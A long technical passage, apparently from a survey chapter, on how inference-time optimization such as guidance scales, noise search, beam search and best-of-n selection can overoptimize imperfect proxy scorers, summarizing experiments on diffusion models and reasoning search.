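The best scale can also differ between prompts. In *Prompt-Aware Classifier Free Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Zhang and Li (2025) preferred w = 2 to SDXL's default of 4 for the prompt "A white car", and w = 7 for a long prompt listing each fruit on a plate.

Trying many scales for every prompt would take too much compute, so they trained a small network to predict the results. To make the training data, they generated several images per prompt at each scale and scored them with four measures:

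- kernel inception distance, which is similar to FID but works better with few images
- CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its text
- ImageReward, a reward model trained on human preferences
- precision and recall

The network predicts these scores at each scale from the prompt's meaning and statistics such as its length. The method then picks the scale with the best weighted total after subtracting a penalty for scales far from a typical value.

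On 3,000 new prompts, FID improved from 31.04 at the default scale to 30.74, and CLIP score rose from 0.31 to 0.33. For a sound generator, three of four quality ratings rose slightly and one fell. These gains are small, and Zhang and Li give no error estimates. CLIP score was also one of the training measures, so its rise partly reflects direct optimization of that proxy. Zhang and Li compared their results only with the default scale, and the best single scale for these prompts might have achieved some of the same gain.

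The choice of training scores mattered more than the average gain. When Zhang and Li trained the network on only kernel inception distance and CLIP score, FID rose to 31.81, worse than with no adjustment. Choosing the optimization pressure separately for each prompt is itself optimization, and it can go wrong if the training scores are too narrow.

### Guidance by the gradient of a reward

Before Ho and Salimans, guidance used a separate classifier. At each step, the sampler used the classifier's gradient to move the noisy image slightly toward a higher probability for the label. The same procedure works with a reward model in place of the classifier. The intended target is then the exponentially reweighted policy for that reward, and the multiplier on the gradient sets the optimization pressure.

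This approach has two practical difficulties. First, the reward must have a gradient, which rules out a person's rating or the size of a compressed file. Second, the sampler works on noisy images, while most reward models were trained only on clean ones. The sampler can score the network's current estimate of the finished image instead, but early estimates are blurry, so their scores are less reliable.

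The larger risk is that following a gradient is also the standard way to fool an image classifier. Tiny changes to the pixels can raise a score greatly without changing what a person sees. Ho and Salimans wondered whether classifier guidance had done well on FID and Inception score because it fooled the classifiers those measures rely on. Their own method uses no classifier gradient and produced a similar trade-off between the two measures, so fooling a classifier isn't needed to explain the trade-off. This result doesn't show that guidance by an explicit reward model avoids the problem.

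Gradients can also move outputs much further than selection can. Best-of-n only returns images that the reference policy produced without guidance, a limit that reward guidance doesn't have. If the reference policy's outputs are normal with mean 1 and variance 1 and the reward is x, reweighting with λ = 5 moves the average to 6. Only one unguided output in 3.5 million is that high or higher, so a reward model's scores there are unlikely to be reliable.

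### Searching over the noise

Best-of-n also works for image generators, with a different starting noise for each candidate. Papers on image generation usually call this random search and call the scorer a verifier. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents noise search as a way to use more computation once extra denoising steps stop helping, which happens after a few dozen. Newer methods also branch or resample partly finished images. Their benefit still depends on the scorer's quality, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes.

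Zero-order search starts from one noise sample, tries several others close to it, moves to whichever gives the highest-scoring image, and repeats. Because it stays near its starting point, it explores less and raises the score more slowly than random search with the same computation. Ma and colleagues regard this as protection against verifier hacking, their term for reward hacking.

Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation*, compared the two methods on infrared street scenes. They adapted FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter image generator, using 1,000 infrared photographs. Many of its images still looked like ordinary photographs in grey, so they trained a verifier to tell the two apart. With enough computation for 12 images per prompt, the results were:

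| Method | Verifier score (× 10) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.12 | 74.6 |
| Zero-order search | 0.42 | 69.2 |
| Random search | 0.60 | 66.7 |

The method that raised the verifier's score most also improved FID most, even though neither search used FID. At this level of optimization, caution only reduced the benefit. The verifier was trained on the same street scenes that FID used for comparison, which probably helped. With only 12 images, the experiment can't show whether random search would start to do harm at several hundred.

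*Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (Ramesh and Mardani, 2025) uses a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, and searches over all of that noise. At each step, the method runs 20 rounds of search. Each round tries four options, some of them small changes to the current noise and others completely new draws, and keeps the one that gives the best predicted image.

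Two of Ramesh and Mardani's rewards were deliberately crude. One was the image's brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the other was how small a file it would compress to. The search raised the average brightness of images generated from ImageNet labels from 0.50 to 0.98. The researchers report that large changes to the noise sometimes produced completely white images, or images of a single colour when the reward was file size, and they recommend smaller changes to prevent this. However, the average of 0.98 comes from their recommended setting, and images that bright can contain little besides white.

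With Stable Diffusion, the images kept more of their content. The search still found shortcuts, such as blurring the picture, hiding or shrinking its subject, or switching from a photographic to a cartoon style. It did this even for prompts that conflicted with the reward, such as a black lizard with a brightness reward.

The size of the changes to the noise is a poor measure of optimization pressure, partly because changes that are too large make the search worse at raising the proxy reward. The average reward was highest at a moderate size and dropped steeply at large ones. Ramesh and Mardani explain that large changes produce noise unlike what the sampler is designed for, so the predicted images stop making sense. More candidates per step didn't always raise the reward either, since the noise that looks best at one step can lead to a worse final image.

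### Checking one scorer with another

Brightness is an obviously bad reward, so anyone can see when the search exploits it. Errors are harder to see with a learned scorer. A common test, cross-scoring, selects images with one scorer and measures them with others.

Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, did this with Infinity-2B, a 2-billion-parameter image generator that builds an image from discrete tokens in 13 stages, from coarse to fine. It isn't a diffusion model, but best-of-n works the same way. They used three scorers on 200 prompts: CLIP score, ImageReward, and a model that predicts from the image alone how attractive people would find it. The table shows the average scores of the images selected from 390 candidates.

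| Selected by | Attractiveness | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Attractiveness | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| CLIP score | 5.83 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| ImageReward | 6.11 | 0.72 | 1.52 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.53 | 0.75 | 1.28 |

The images selected by each scorer show a large gain on that scorer's own score, as they must, so the other columns are more informative. Selecting for attractiveness made images match their prompts less well than no selection did, and selecting by CLIP score made them slightly less attractive. Of the three scorers, only ImageReward could be used for selection without lowering either of the other scores.

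Most of the harm had already happened by 54 candidates, where selecting for attractiveness had lowered CLIP score to 0.68 and ImageReward to 0.88, close to the values at 390. If matching the prompt is the true reward, the peak for this scorer is below 54 candidates and may be at 1. The scores that the search maximized did not show this harm, because they kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates, up to 500.

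Cross-scoring still compares one learned scorer with another. Riise and colleagues also used T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with 1,800 prompts and its own automatic checks for specific image features, such as whether the right object has the right colour. They selected the best of 195 images for each prompt, this time adding LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures.

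| Feature checked | No selection | By attractiveness | By CLIP score | By ImageReward | By average rank on those three | By LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Shape | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Texture | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Spatial relations | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Counting | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
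| Complex prompts | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Selecting for attractiveness meant generating 195 images to get a result no better than the first one in any category, and worse in three. ImageReward did best on colour, shape and texture. It barely helped with spatial relations, such as one object being to the left of another, where LLaVA-OneVision was far better. The best scorer therefore depends on which features the prompt specifies.

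Selecting images by their average rank across three scorers did worse than selecting by ImageReward alone in four of the six categories, probably because one of the three scorers does not use the prompt. However, it never did worse than no selection. Ma and colleagues had combined scorers in the same way.

Comparisons between methods can also mislead when the same scorer chose the images and measured the gains. Riise and colleagues report that Infinity-2B, with a search that keeps the best partial images at each stage, beats FLUX.1-dev with noise search on all three scores. But Infinity-2B's three scores come from separate searches, each maximizing the score reported for it. The search that reached an attractiveness of 7.75 had a CLIP score of 0.67, below the 0.71 without search.

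The results on T2I-CompBench++ are a fairer test, because the benchmark's checks were not used to select the images. Riise and colleagues report that Ma and colleagues' search over 64 images raised FLUX.1-dev's scores in all six of the benchmark's categories, by 0.02 to 0.09. Infinity-2B gained 0.03 to 0.17 with its own search. Noise search with a reasonable scorer improves diffusion models' images at these candidate counts, but no one has shown where the improvement stops.

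Scorers' ratings differ even more for video. Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *CachedSearch*, generated eight videos for each prompt and selected one using ImageReward, which scored eight still frames. They then scored all the videos with VideoScore, which also rates motion and consistency over time. Across 467 prompts, selecting with ImageReward achieved only 21% of the improvement that selecting with VideoScore would have. The two scorers' rankings of the same eight videos had a median correlation of 0.24.

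Some of this disagreement is harmless, because VideoScore gave the eight videos for a prompt very similar ratings, typically spread by less than 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Choosing a video other than the one it rated highest therefore often lowered the VideoScore rating only slightly. Still, the disagreement makes a gain in ImageReward weak evidence that a video is better in other ways.

Agreement between scorers can be misleading too. Saini and colleagues also tested a shortcut that speeds up video generation by reusing some of the network's earlier calculations. At its most aggressive setting, the shortcut reduced motion by 8%, measured directly from the movement of pixels between frames. Yet ImageReward and VideoScore both gave higher scores to the videos made with the shortcut, and VideoScore rated them as more dynamic in 92% of comparisons.

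## Search width and depth in step-by-step reasoning

Best-of-n scores only finished solutions. A long solution can go wrong at any step, and completing it after a mistake wastes computation. Search methods therefore score partial solutions and drop the weak ones early. In beam search, the model writes several possible first steps, a scorer ranks them, and the program keeps the best few. The model then writes several continuations of each, the scorer ranks them all together, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. The search's width is the number of partial solutions it keeps each time, and its depth is the number of times it selects. Other kinds of tree search look a few steps ahead before scoring, or return to a branch they left earlier.

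The scorer is often a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Some of these models predict whether the latest step is correct, while others estimate the chance that the partial solution will lead to a correct answer.

### Selecting at every step compounds the pressure

Suppose a solution has ten steps, and at each step the program draws four candidates and keeps the best. Each selection adds 0.64 nats of KL divergence, by the best-of-n formula. These add up over the ten steps, so the finished solution's distribution is 6.4 nats from the reference policy. Best-of-4 on complete solutions also has the model write 40 steps, but it moves the distribution by only 0.64 nats. Best-of-n would need about 1,600 complete solutions to reach 6.4 nats.

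Selecting at every step also amplifies a scorer's mistakes more than selecting among complete solutions does. Suppose half of all steps use confident wording, and the scorer always prefers confident steps, whether or not they are right. Out of 10 steps, an average of 5 are confident without selection, 6.6 in the best of four complete solutions, and 9.4 when choosing the best of four candidates at each step. More than half of the solutions from stepwise selection are confident in all ten steps, compared with about 1 in 1,000 without selection.

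When the scorer is right, this compounding is the main advantage of search. If a model has a one-half chance of getting each of ten steps right, only one complete solution in 1,024 is right throughout, on average. Best-of-n needs on the order of 1,000 solutions to find one, but a search with a perfect scorer needs only a few candidates per step. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the basic case for search. In its analysis, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the length of the answer for best-of-n, but grows much more slowly for beam search under certain conditions.

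Beam search can't recover a partial solution that it has dropped. He et al. study a version that ranks partial answers by the language model's probabilities, estimated from samples, and uses a reward model only to choose the final answer. They construct a case where the right next token always has a probability of 1 in 50. With up to 156 samples per partial answer, the search loses the right answer at least half the time, even though the right token appears about three times in 156 samples. Rare wrong tokens that happen to come up several times take its place. Discarding tokens that appear too rarely reduces the number of samples needed from roughly 50 squared to roughly a multiple of 50.

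Their guarantee assumes that at every length, the right partial answer has a higher average log probability per token than any rival. This is close to assuming that the model already favours the right answer. They give an example where this assumption fails and a search that keeps one partial answer loses the best one at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

### Earlier evidence from translation and games

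Researchers knew that more search could make results worse long before they applied it to reasoning. In 2017, Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles reported that widening the beam improved neural machine translation up to a point and then made it worse. Beam search looks for the translation the model considers most probable, and the model can give a higher probability to a translation that is too short than to a good one.

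Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau found a similar problem with search depth. A game program typically looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and picks its move on the assumption that both players will choose the best moves according to those scores. Nau showed that in some simple board games with imperfect scores, looking further ahead made the program choose worse moves, an effect that became known as game-tree pathology. It isn't universal, since chess programs generally play better when they search deeper.

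### Two scorers at four widths

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested whether wider beams harm reasoning in language models. They used MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects including maths, medicine and logic, and three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At width k, the program generated k continuations of each of the k partial solutions and kept the best k of the k² candidates, so at width 1 there was no selection.

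They compared two scorers. One was perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to the language model (lower is better). It requires no extra training, but it rewards fluent text even when it is wrong. The other was a process reward model trained on maths solutions. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over subjects.

| Scorer | Model | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 | Change from 1 to 4 |
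|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 | +0.1 |
| Perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 | −5.4 |
| Perplexity | Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 | −3.9 |
| Process reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 | +3.4 |
| Process reward model | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 | +6.2 |
| Process reward model | Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 | +8.9 |

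The contrast between the scorers is convincing because all three models did better at width 4 with the process reward model. Either fall under perplexity could be chance, since the standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. No model got clearly worse with the process reward model, but 4 is a small maximum width. A single run at width 4 on one subject took about a week on one GPU.

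### Does their limit explain the falls?

Dalal and colleagues derive a limit on the number of candidates in a single selection. They assume that exactly one of the n candidates is correct, that its true quality is Δ above that of the others, and that every score contains independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The best of the n − 1 incorrect candidates benefits from luck, by roughly σ√(2 log(n − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ gives the limit:

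n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

The ratio Δ/σ is the scorer's signal-to-noise ratio. A ratio of 2.33 gives a limit of about 16 candidates, or width 4, and a ratio near zero gives 2 candidates, or width 1. The limit depends exponentially on the square of the ratio, so a slightly better scorer allows a much wider search. But the limit, like Yano and colleagues' crossover formula, overestimates the best score that incorrect candidates get by chance. At a ratio of 2.33, it takes about 60 incorrect candidates, rather than the 15 the limit implies, for their best score to match the correct candidate's on average.

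A larger problem is that nothing goes wrong when the number of candidates reaches the limit. The second and third columns below give the chance of choosing the one correct candidate at a ratio of 2.33. The last column assumes a much worse scorer, with a ratio of 0.5 and a limit of about 2 candidates. But it also assumes that half of the reference policy's candidates are correct, however many it generates.

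| Candidates | One correct: random pick | One correct: top score | Half correct on average: top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

If we assume that only one candidate is correct, every added candidate is wrong, so accuracy falls from the start. It falls much faster when picking at random. Picking the top-scoring candidate is always more accurate than picking at random in this set-up, because the incorrect candidates are all equally likely to score highest and the correct one is more likely to.

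If the number of correct candidates grows with n, accuracy keeps rising, even far beyond the supposed limit. This fits Gui and colleagues' proof that independent normal noise never makes best-of-n worse as n grows. The same reasoning applies at every step of a search. If each selection favours correct partial solutions, repeated selection increases their share further.

Dalal and colleagues argue that their limit on search width is cautious because it assumes only one correct candidate, and they call it a lower bound on the safe width. But they also call it the maximum useful width and expect wider search to do harm. That doesn't follow from a lower bound, since the safe width could be larger than the limit.

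If the falls with perplexity as the scorer are real, the scorer's errors must depend on whether a step is correct. Wrong steps might be more predictable on average, for example because they use stock phrases. Their scores might also be more spread out, which would make them more likely to get the top score, as in the earlier account of best-of-n. In either case, repeated selection would make the damage worse. Perplexity also covers the whole text so far, so a misleadingly fluent early step keeps improving the scores of everything after it.

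To find out, one would compare the scores of correct and incorrect steps. Dalal and colleagues suggest estimating the signal-to-noise ratio from labelled problems, but they don't report an estimate for MR-BEN. They therefore inferred their limits for the two scorers from the accuracy results rather than predicting them independently.

They also examined 25 biology questions that Mistral answered correctly at width 1 and incorrectly at width 4. The wrong solutions consistently had better perplexity scores. This is weak evidence, because search at width 4 tends to find better-scoring solutions whether they are right or wrong.

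### Wide search on easy and hard problems

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used much larger searches. PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, answered 500 competition maths questions with a budget of up to 256 generated solutions each. A process reward model estimated the chance of reaching a correct answer from each step. After both best-of-n and beam search, the program added up the scores of solutions with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total.

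Beam search was much better than best-of-n at small budgets, but often worse at large ones. The results depended on how hard the questions were for the model, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Difficulty | Beam search as the budget rose from 4 to 256 |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Accuracy fell, while best-of-n showed no such decline |
| 3 and 4 | Consistently better than best-of-n |
| 5 | Little progress with any method |

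Snell and colleagues explain that on easy questions the reward model is mostly right, so more search mainly exploits its remaining errors. On harder questions the language model seldom finds a correct solution by itself, so guidance from the reward model helps more. They also found direct signs of exploitation. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

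The training data made a large difference too. Even best-of-n easily exploited the first process reward model, which was trained on human labels for GPT-4's solutions. The researchers suspect that PaLM 2's solutions were too different from GPT-4's. They replaced the human labels with success rates estimated by completing PaLM 2's partial solutions many times.

Choosing the method by question difficulty nearly matched or beat best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. This comparison excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 solutions per question. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also found that the best search strategy depends on difficulty, as well as on the language model and the process reward model.

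Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, seem to have found the opposite pattern. They compared beam search with plain sampling by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one returned solution is correct. The table shows beam search's lead or deficit in coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH dataset. The outcome value model estimates the chance of eventual success, and the process reward model predicts whether each step is correct.

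| MATH level | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Beam search did worse even though it used more computation, generating eight candidates per step for every solution it returned. With the outcome value model, it usually failed because, at some step, it dropped every promising partial solution it had. This happened in 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and dataset. A partial solution counted as promising if at least one of several attempts to complete it reached the right answer.

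The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the generated solutions is correct, so it increases with variety, which plain sampling has and beam search removes. On easy problems, beam search loses little coverage because almost any 32 solutions include a correct one. On hard problems, it may drop the only promising route. Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final answer, and on moderately hard questions better guidance apparently outweighed the loss of variety. Coverage is the right measure when a reliable check can pick out the correct solution, as in formal theorem proving.

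Yu, Li and Wang also tried soft selection, as in soft best-of-n, on the partial solutions. On MATH, this raised the share of selection steps that kept at least one promising partial solution by 2.8 to 6.1 percentage points, with the largest gain at the highest temperature, 10. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, as they should after training on labels of 0 and 1, a temperature of 10 makes the best candidate only about 1.1 times as likely as the worst. Choosing almost at random therefore kept promising partial solutions more often than taking the top scorers did. This may be because the top scorers were often near copies of one another. If so, some variety in the beam would help even with a good scorer.

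Wide beams can also overoptimize in ordinary writing tasks. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. They show that searching for such a model's most probable answer is equivalent to searching for an answer with a high learned reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

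GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones that people had preferred. A beam of 5 raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over no search, but wider beams lowered it and made the summaries much longer. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so the win rates probably understate how much the wider beams reduced quality.

### Evidence on depth

Depth is harder to test because changing it usually changes other things too. Snell and colleagues tried a search that wrote up to three further steps before scoring each candidate. It generally did worse than the other methods on the same budget, which they attribute partly to its greater ability to exploit the reward model. But looking three steps ahead took four times as much computation per candidate, so a budget of 256 solutions allowed a beam search with only 64 candidates per step. The result shows that looking ahead was a poor use of computation, but not that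 it would do harm at the same width.

In *ThoughtProbe*, Wang and Xu (2025) varied search width and depth separately, each from 1 to 6. Their scorer was a simple classifier trained to recognize step-by-step reasoning from the language model's internal activations. With Phi-1.5, a small language model, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at a depth of 3 or 4 and then gradually declined. Accuracy rose with width up to about 4, then levelled off.

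The decline with depth has at least two possible explanations. Wang and Xu suggest that errors accumulate in deeper searches. But they also fixed the total length at 240 tokens, so steps shrank from 80 tokens at a depth of 3 to 40 at a depth of 6. Shorter steps are probably harder to score because they are more likely to end in the middle of an idea. The experiment tested how often to select within a solution of fixed length, and the best frequency may differ for longer solutions.

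Choosing the final answer was a bigger problem than search depth. In a related test with Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the search found at least one correct answer for 85% of problems, but taking the answer with the highest final score was right for only 28%. A majority vote was right for 39%, and adding up the scores for each answer and choosing the highest total was right for 38%.

Zeer, Shbib and colleagues (2026), in *Look Ahead*, tested search in a simulated task where a robot had to push a T-shaped block to cover at least 95% of a target. Beam search tried small variations on the robot policy's planned movements and scored them by how much of the target the block would cover. An exact copy of the simulator predicted this coverage, so the scorer's only weakness was that covering more of the target soon isn't always the best way to cover all of it eventually.

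| Candidates per step | Width | Depth | Success rate | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | – | 0% | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 18% | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 18% | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 18% | 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 18% | 33 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 18% | 47 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 10% | 87 |

When the width doubled from 4 to 8, the success rate fell from 18% to 10%, average reward fell from 103 to 92, and the running time nearly doubled. Each setting had only 50 attempts, so the drop in success rate is a difference of four successes and could easily be chance. Success rate and average reward were the same at all three depths, so the extra levels probably rarely changed what the robot did.

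Zeer and colleagues also tried searching only when the planned movement would reduce coverage by more than 5 percentage points. This cut running time to about a third and raised the success rate at width 8. They suggest that searching less often gave the scorer fewer chances to favour a movement that looked good only in the short term.

These experiments give better evidence of harm from width than from depth. None of them shows a clear drop in performance from looking further ahead when width and step length are held fixed.

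### Samplers that can backtrack

Another way to handle imperfect process reward models is to let the program undo earlier choices. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* shows how small errors grow when it can't. Suppose a model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and a string is valid only if it contains no *c*. The scorer is perfect except that it overrates any string ending in *a* by 10%. A sampler that uses these scores to choose one letter at a time writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This bias is hard to notice in a string of 100 letters, but in a string of 10,000 the expected number of *a*'s is nearly five standard deviations too high.

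The paper's sampler, VGB, randomly adds a token to a partial answer or deletes the last one, choosing among the possible moves in proportion to their weights. The weight for adding a particular token is the reference policy's probability for that token times the estimated value of the longer answer. The weight for deleting the last token is the estimated value of the current answer. For technical reasons, the sampler also stays where it is half the time. If a step leads to partial answers with low estimates, the sampler is therefore likely to go back and try something else.

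To see why this stops errors from building up, multiply all these odds by the reference policy's probability of the current partial answer. The link between any partial answer v and the one before it then has the same weight in both directions:

w(v) = p(v) × estimated value of v

In the long run, a random walk with symmetric weights visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished answer y has only one link, so the walk visits it in proportion to p(y) times its final value. Errors in the estimates for partial answers affect how long the sampler takes and how often it visits partial answers, but not the relative frequency of finished answers.

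Backtracking fixes errors in the step scores but not in the final value, which must be exact. If that value is an exponential of a flawed proxy reward, the sampler approaches the exponentially reweighted policy for that reward, with the same risk of overoptimization, so someone still has to choose λ.

Sampling also avoids a weakness that beam search has even with perfect estimates. In an example from the paper, here with answers of 20 random binary digits, every answer that starts with 1 earns a reward of 1/512. An answer that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and otherwise earns nothing. Answers that start with 0 therefore earn 1/1,024 on average, and beam search drops all of them by the halfway point unless its width exceeds 512. As in the earlier example of answers that open with "Yes" or "No", the low average hides a few excellent continuations. A sampler that chooses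 answers in proportion to their probability times their reward finds one that earns 1 a third of the time.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, which for an answer with H steps grows roughly as H³ in the basic version and H² in a modified one. The strongest guarantee also requires every estimate to be within a constant factor of the true value. A weaker guarantee allows larger errors on some partial answers, but a small average squared error in the logarithms of the estimates isn't enough to ensure it.

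So far, VGB has been tested on small tasks. On sequences of matching brackets, no setting of either of two standard methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than a sampler that never backtracked, and did about as well on two other measures. When VGB was used to write 32-token sentences without the letter "e", the sentences were also more coherent. The paper reports no results on long maths solutions.

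## Finding the peak with a small set of trusted scores

The most direct way to choose a setting is to collect trusted scores for a sample of outputs and see how true reward changes with optimization pressure. Trusted scores are either measurements of true reward, such as human ratings or checks against an answer key, or scores from a judge model accepted as a substitute. They are usually expensive, so it is worth learning as much as possible from each one.

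### One scored batch gives the whole curve

The obvious way to measure best-of-16 is to draw 16 candidates, record the true reward of the one with the highest proxy reward, and repeat. Each measurement takes 16 new candidates, and none of them is reused to measure best-of-32. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a language model that answers questions using a web browser, gives a more efficient estimator in an appendix. The estimator draws a single batch of N candidates and averages the best-of-n result over every subset of size n.

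There is no need to list the subsets. Sort the candidates by proxy reward, from lowest to highest. Candidate i wins a subset if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 candidates below it, so its share of the wins is

weight of candidate i = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the average of the true rewards with these weights. It is unbiased, because each subset is a fair sample of n candidates.

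Suppose that four candidates, in rising order of proxy reward, have true rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4:

| n | Weights | Estimated true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 |

The peak is at n = 2. Beyond that, too much of the weight goes to the top-scoring candidate, which is mediocre. A single prompt is weak evidence, so in practice the curve is an average over many prompts. Gao and colleagues used this estimator for their best-of-n curves.

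The estimate gets less precise as n approaches N, because fewer candidates share the weight. With 256 labelled candidates for a prompt, the estimate for n = 4 is about as precise as a plain average of 111 labels. This falls to about 30 labels for n = 16, about 7 for n = 64, and one for n = 256. The batch gives no estimate for n above 256.

Labelling a whole batch is practical when a program checks the answers. If people have to do it, they can keep the candidates in the order the model wrote them and label only those with a higher proxy reward than every earlier one. The k-th candidate meets this condition with probability 1/k, so a batch of 64 contains about 4.7 such candidates on average (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/64). Their labels give the result of best-of-n for every n from 1 to 64, so a thousand prompts need about 4,700 labels instead of 64,000. Each prompt's curve is noisier because it comes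 from one ordering instead of all subsets, but the labelling time saved can be spent on more prompts.

### How HedgeTune finds the peak

HedgeTune, the method from Khalaf and colleagues, also works for soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. It looks for the point where the curve is flat:

1. Collect outputs from the reference policy, each with a proxy reward and a true reward.
2. Convert each proxy reward to its percentile u, and write r(u) for the true reward at that percentile.
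3. Write the expected true reward as the average of r(u) over the percentiles that the method selects, and take its derivative with respect to the setting.
4. Find where the derivative is zero, using a standard numerical method such as bisection. For best-of-n, round the answer to a whole number.

For best-of-n, differentiating the selected percentile's density, n·uⁿ⁻¹, with respect to n gives the condition

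∫₀¹ r(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor 1 + n log u is negative at percentiles below exp(−1/n) and positive above. Raising n shifts weight from the lower percentiles to the higher ones, and at the peak the resulting gain and loss in average trusted score are equal.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with a true reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which is highest at the 92nd percentile and zero at the very top. The expected true reward is then proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5. If the highest possible true reward is 1, best-of-12 and best-of-13 tie exactly at about 0.68, compared with 0.19 for a single candidate and 0.27 for best-of-100.

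Soft best-of-n has no simple formula for the selected percentile, but the condition is still easy to interpret. Raising λ shifts the selection towards candidates with higher proxy percentiles. This helps if, within a typical set of n candidates, the ones with higher percentiles also tend to have higher true rewards. At the peak, the two are uncorrelated on average:

E[Cov(r(U), U | the n candidates)] = 0

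Here U is the percentile of the selected candidate, and the covariance uses the selection probabilities at the current λ. HedgeTune estimates this average by simulating many sets of candidates. The formula comes from the paper's appendix. The version in the main text takes the covariance over all sets at once, which gives an incorrect condition. With one candidate, for example, λ has no effect, so the derivative must be zero, but the covariance in the main text usually isn't.

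### How well it has worked

Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on the 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post described earlier. They used one reward model's scores as the true reward and made flawed proxies by reversing the order of the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. True reward rose and then fell under both best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, and HedgeTune located the peaks.

The experiment measured success by how often the selected summary's true reward was at least 10% higher than that of a random summary. The 10% gain from soft best-of-n mentioned earlier is a gain on this measure, not in average true reward. Because every summary had a true score, the experiment shows that the calculation works with plentiful labels, but not that a small set is enough.

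Their second test used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and reward models for simulating human feedback. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote 12,600 answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold scores. The researchers trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with either no label noise or 25%. They trained each kind of proxy with four random seeds and used them all to score the answers to 800 prompts.

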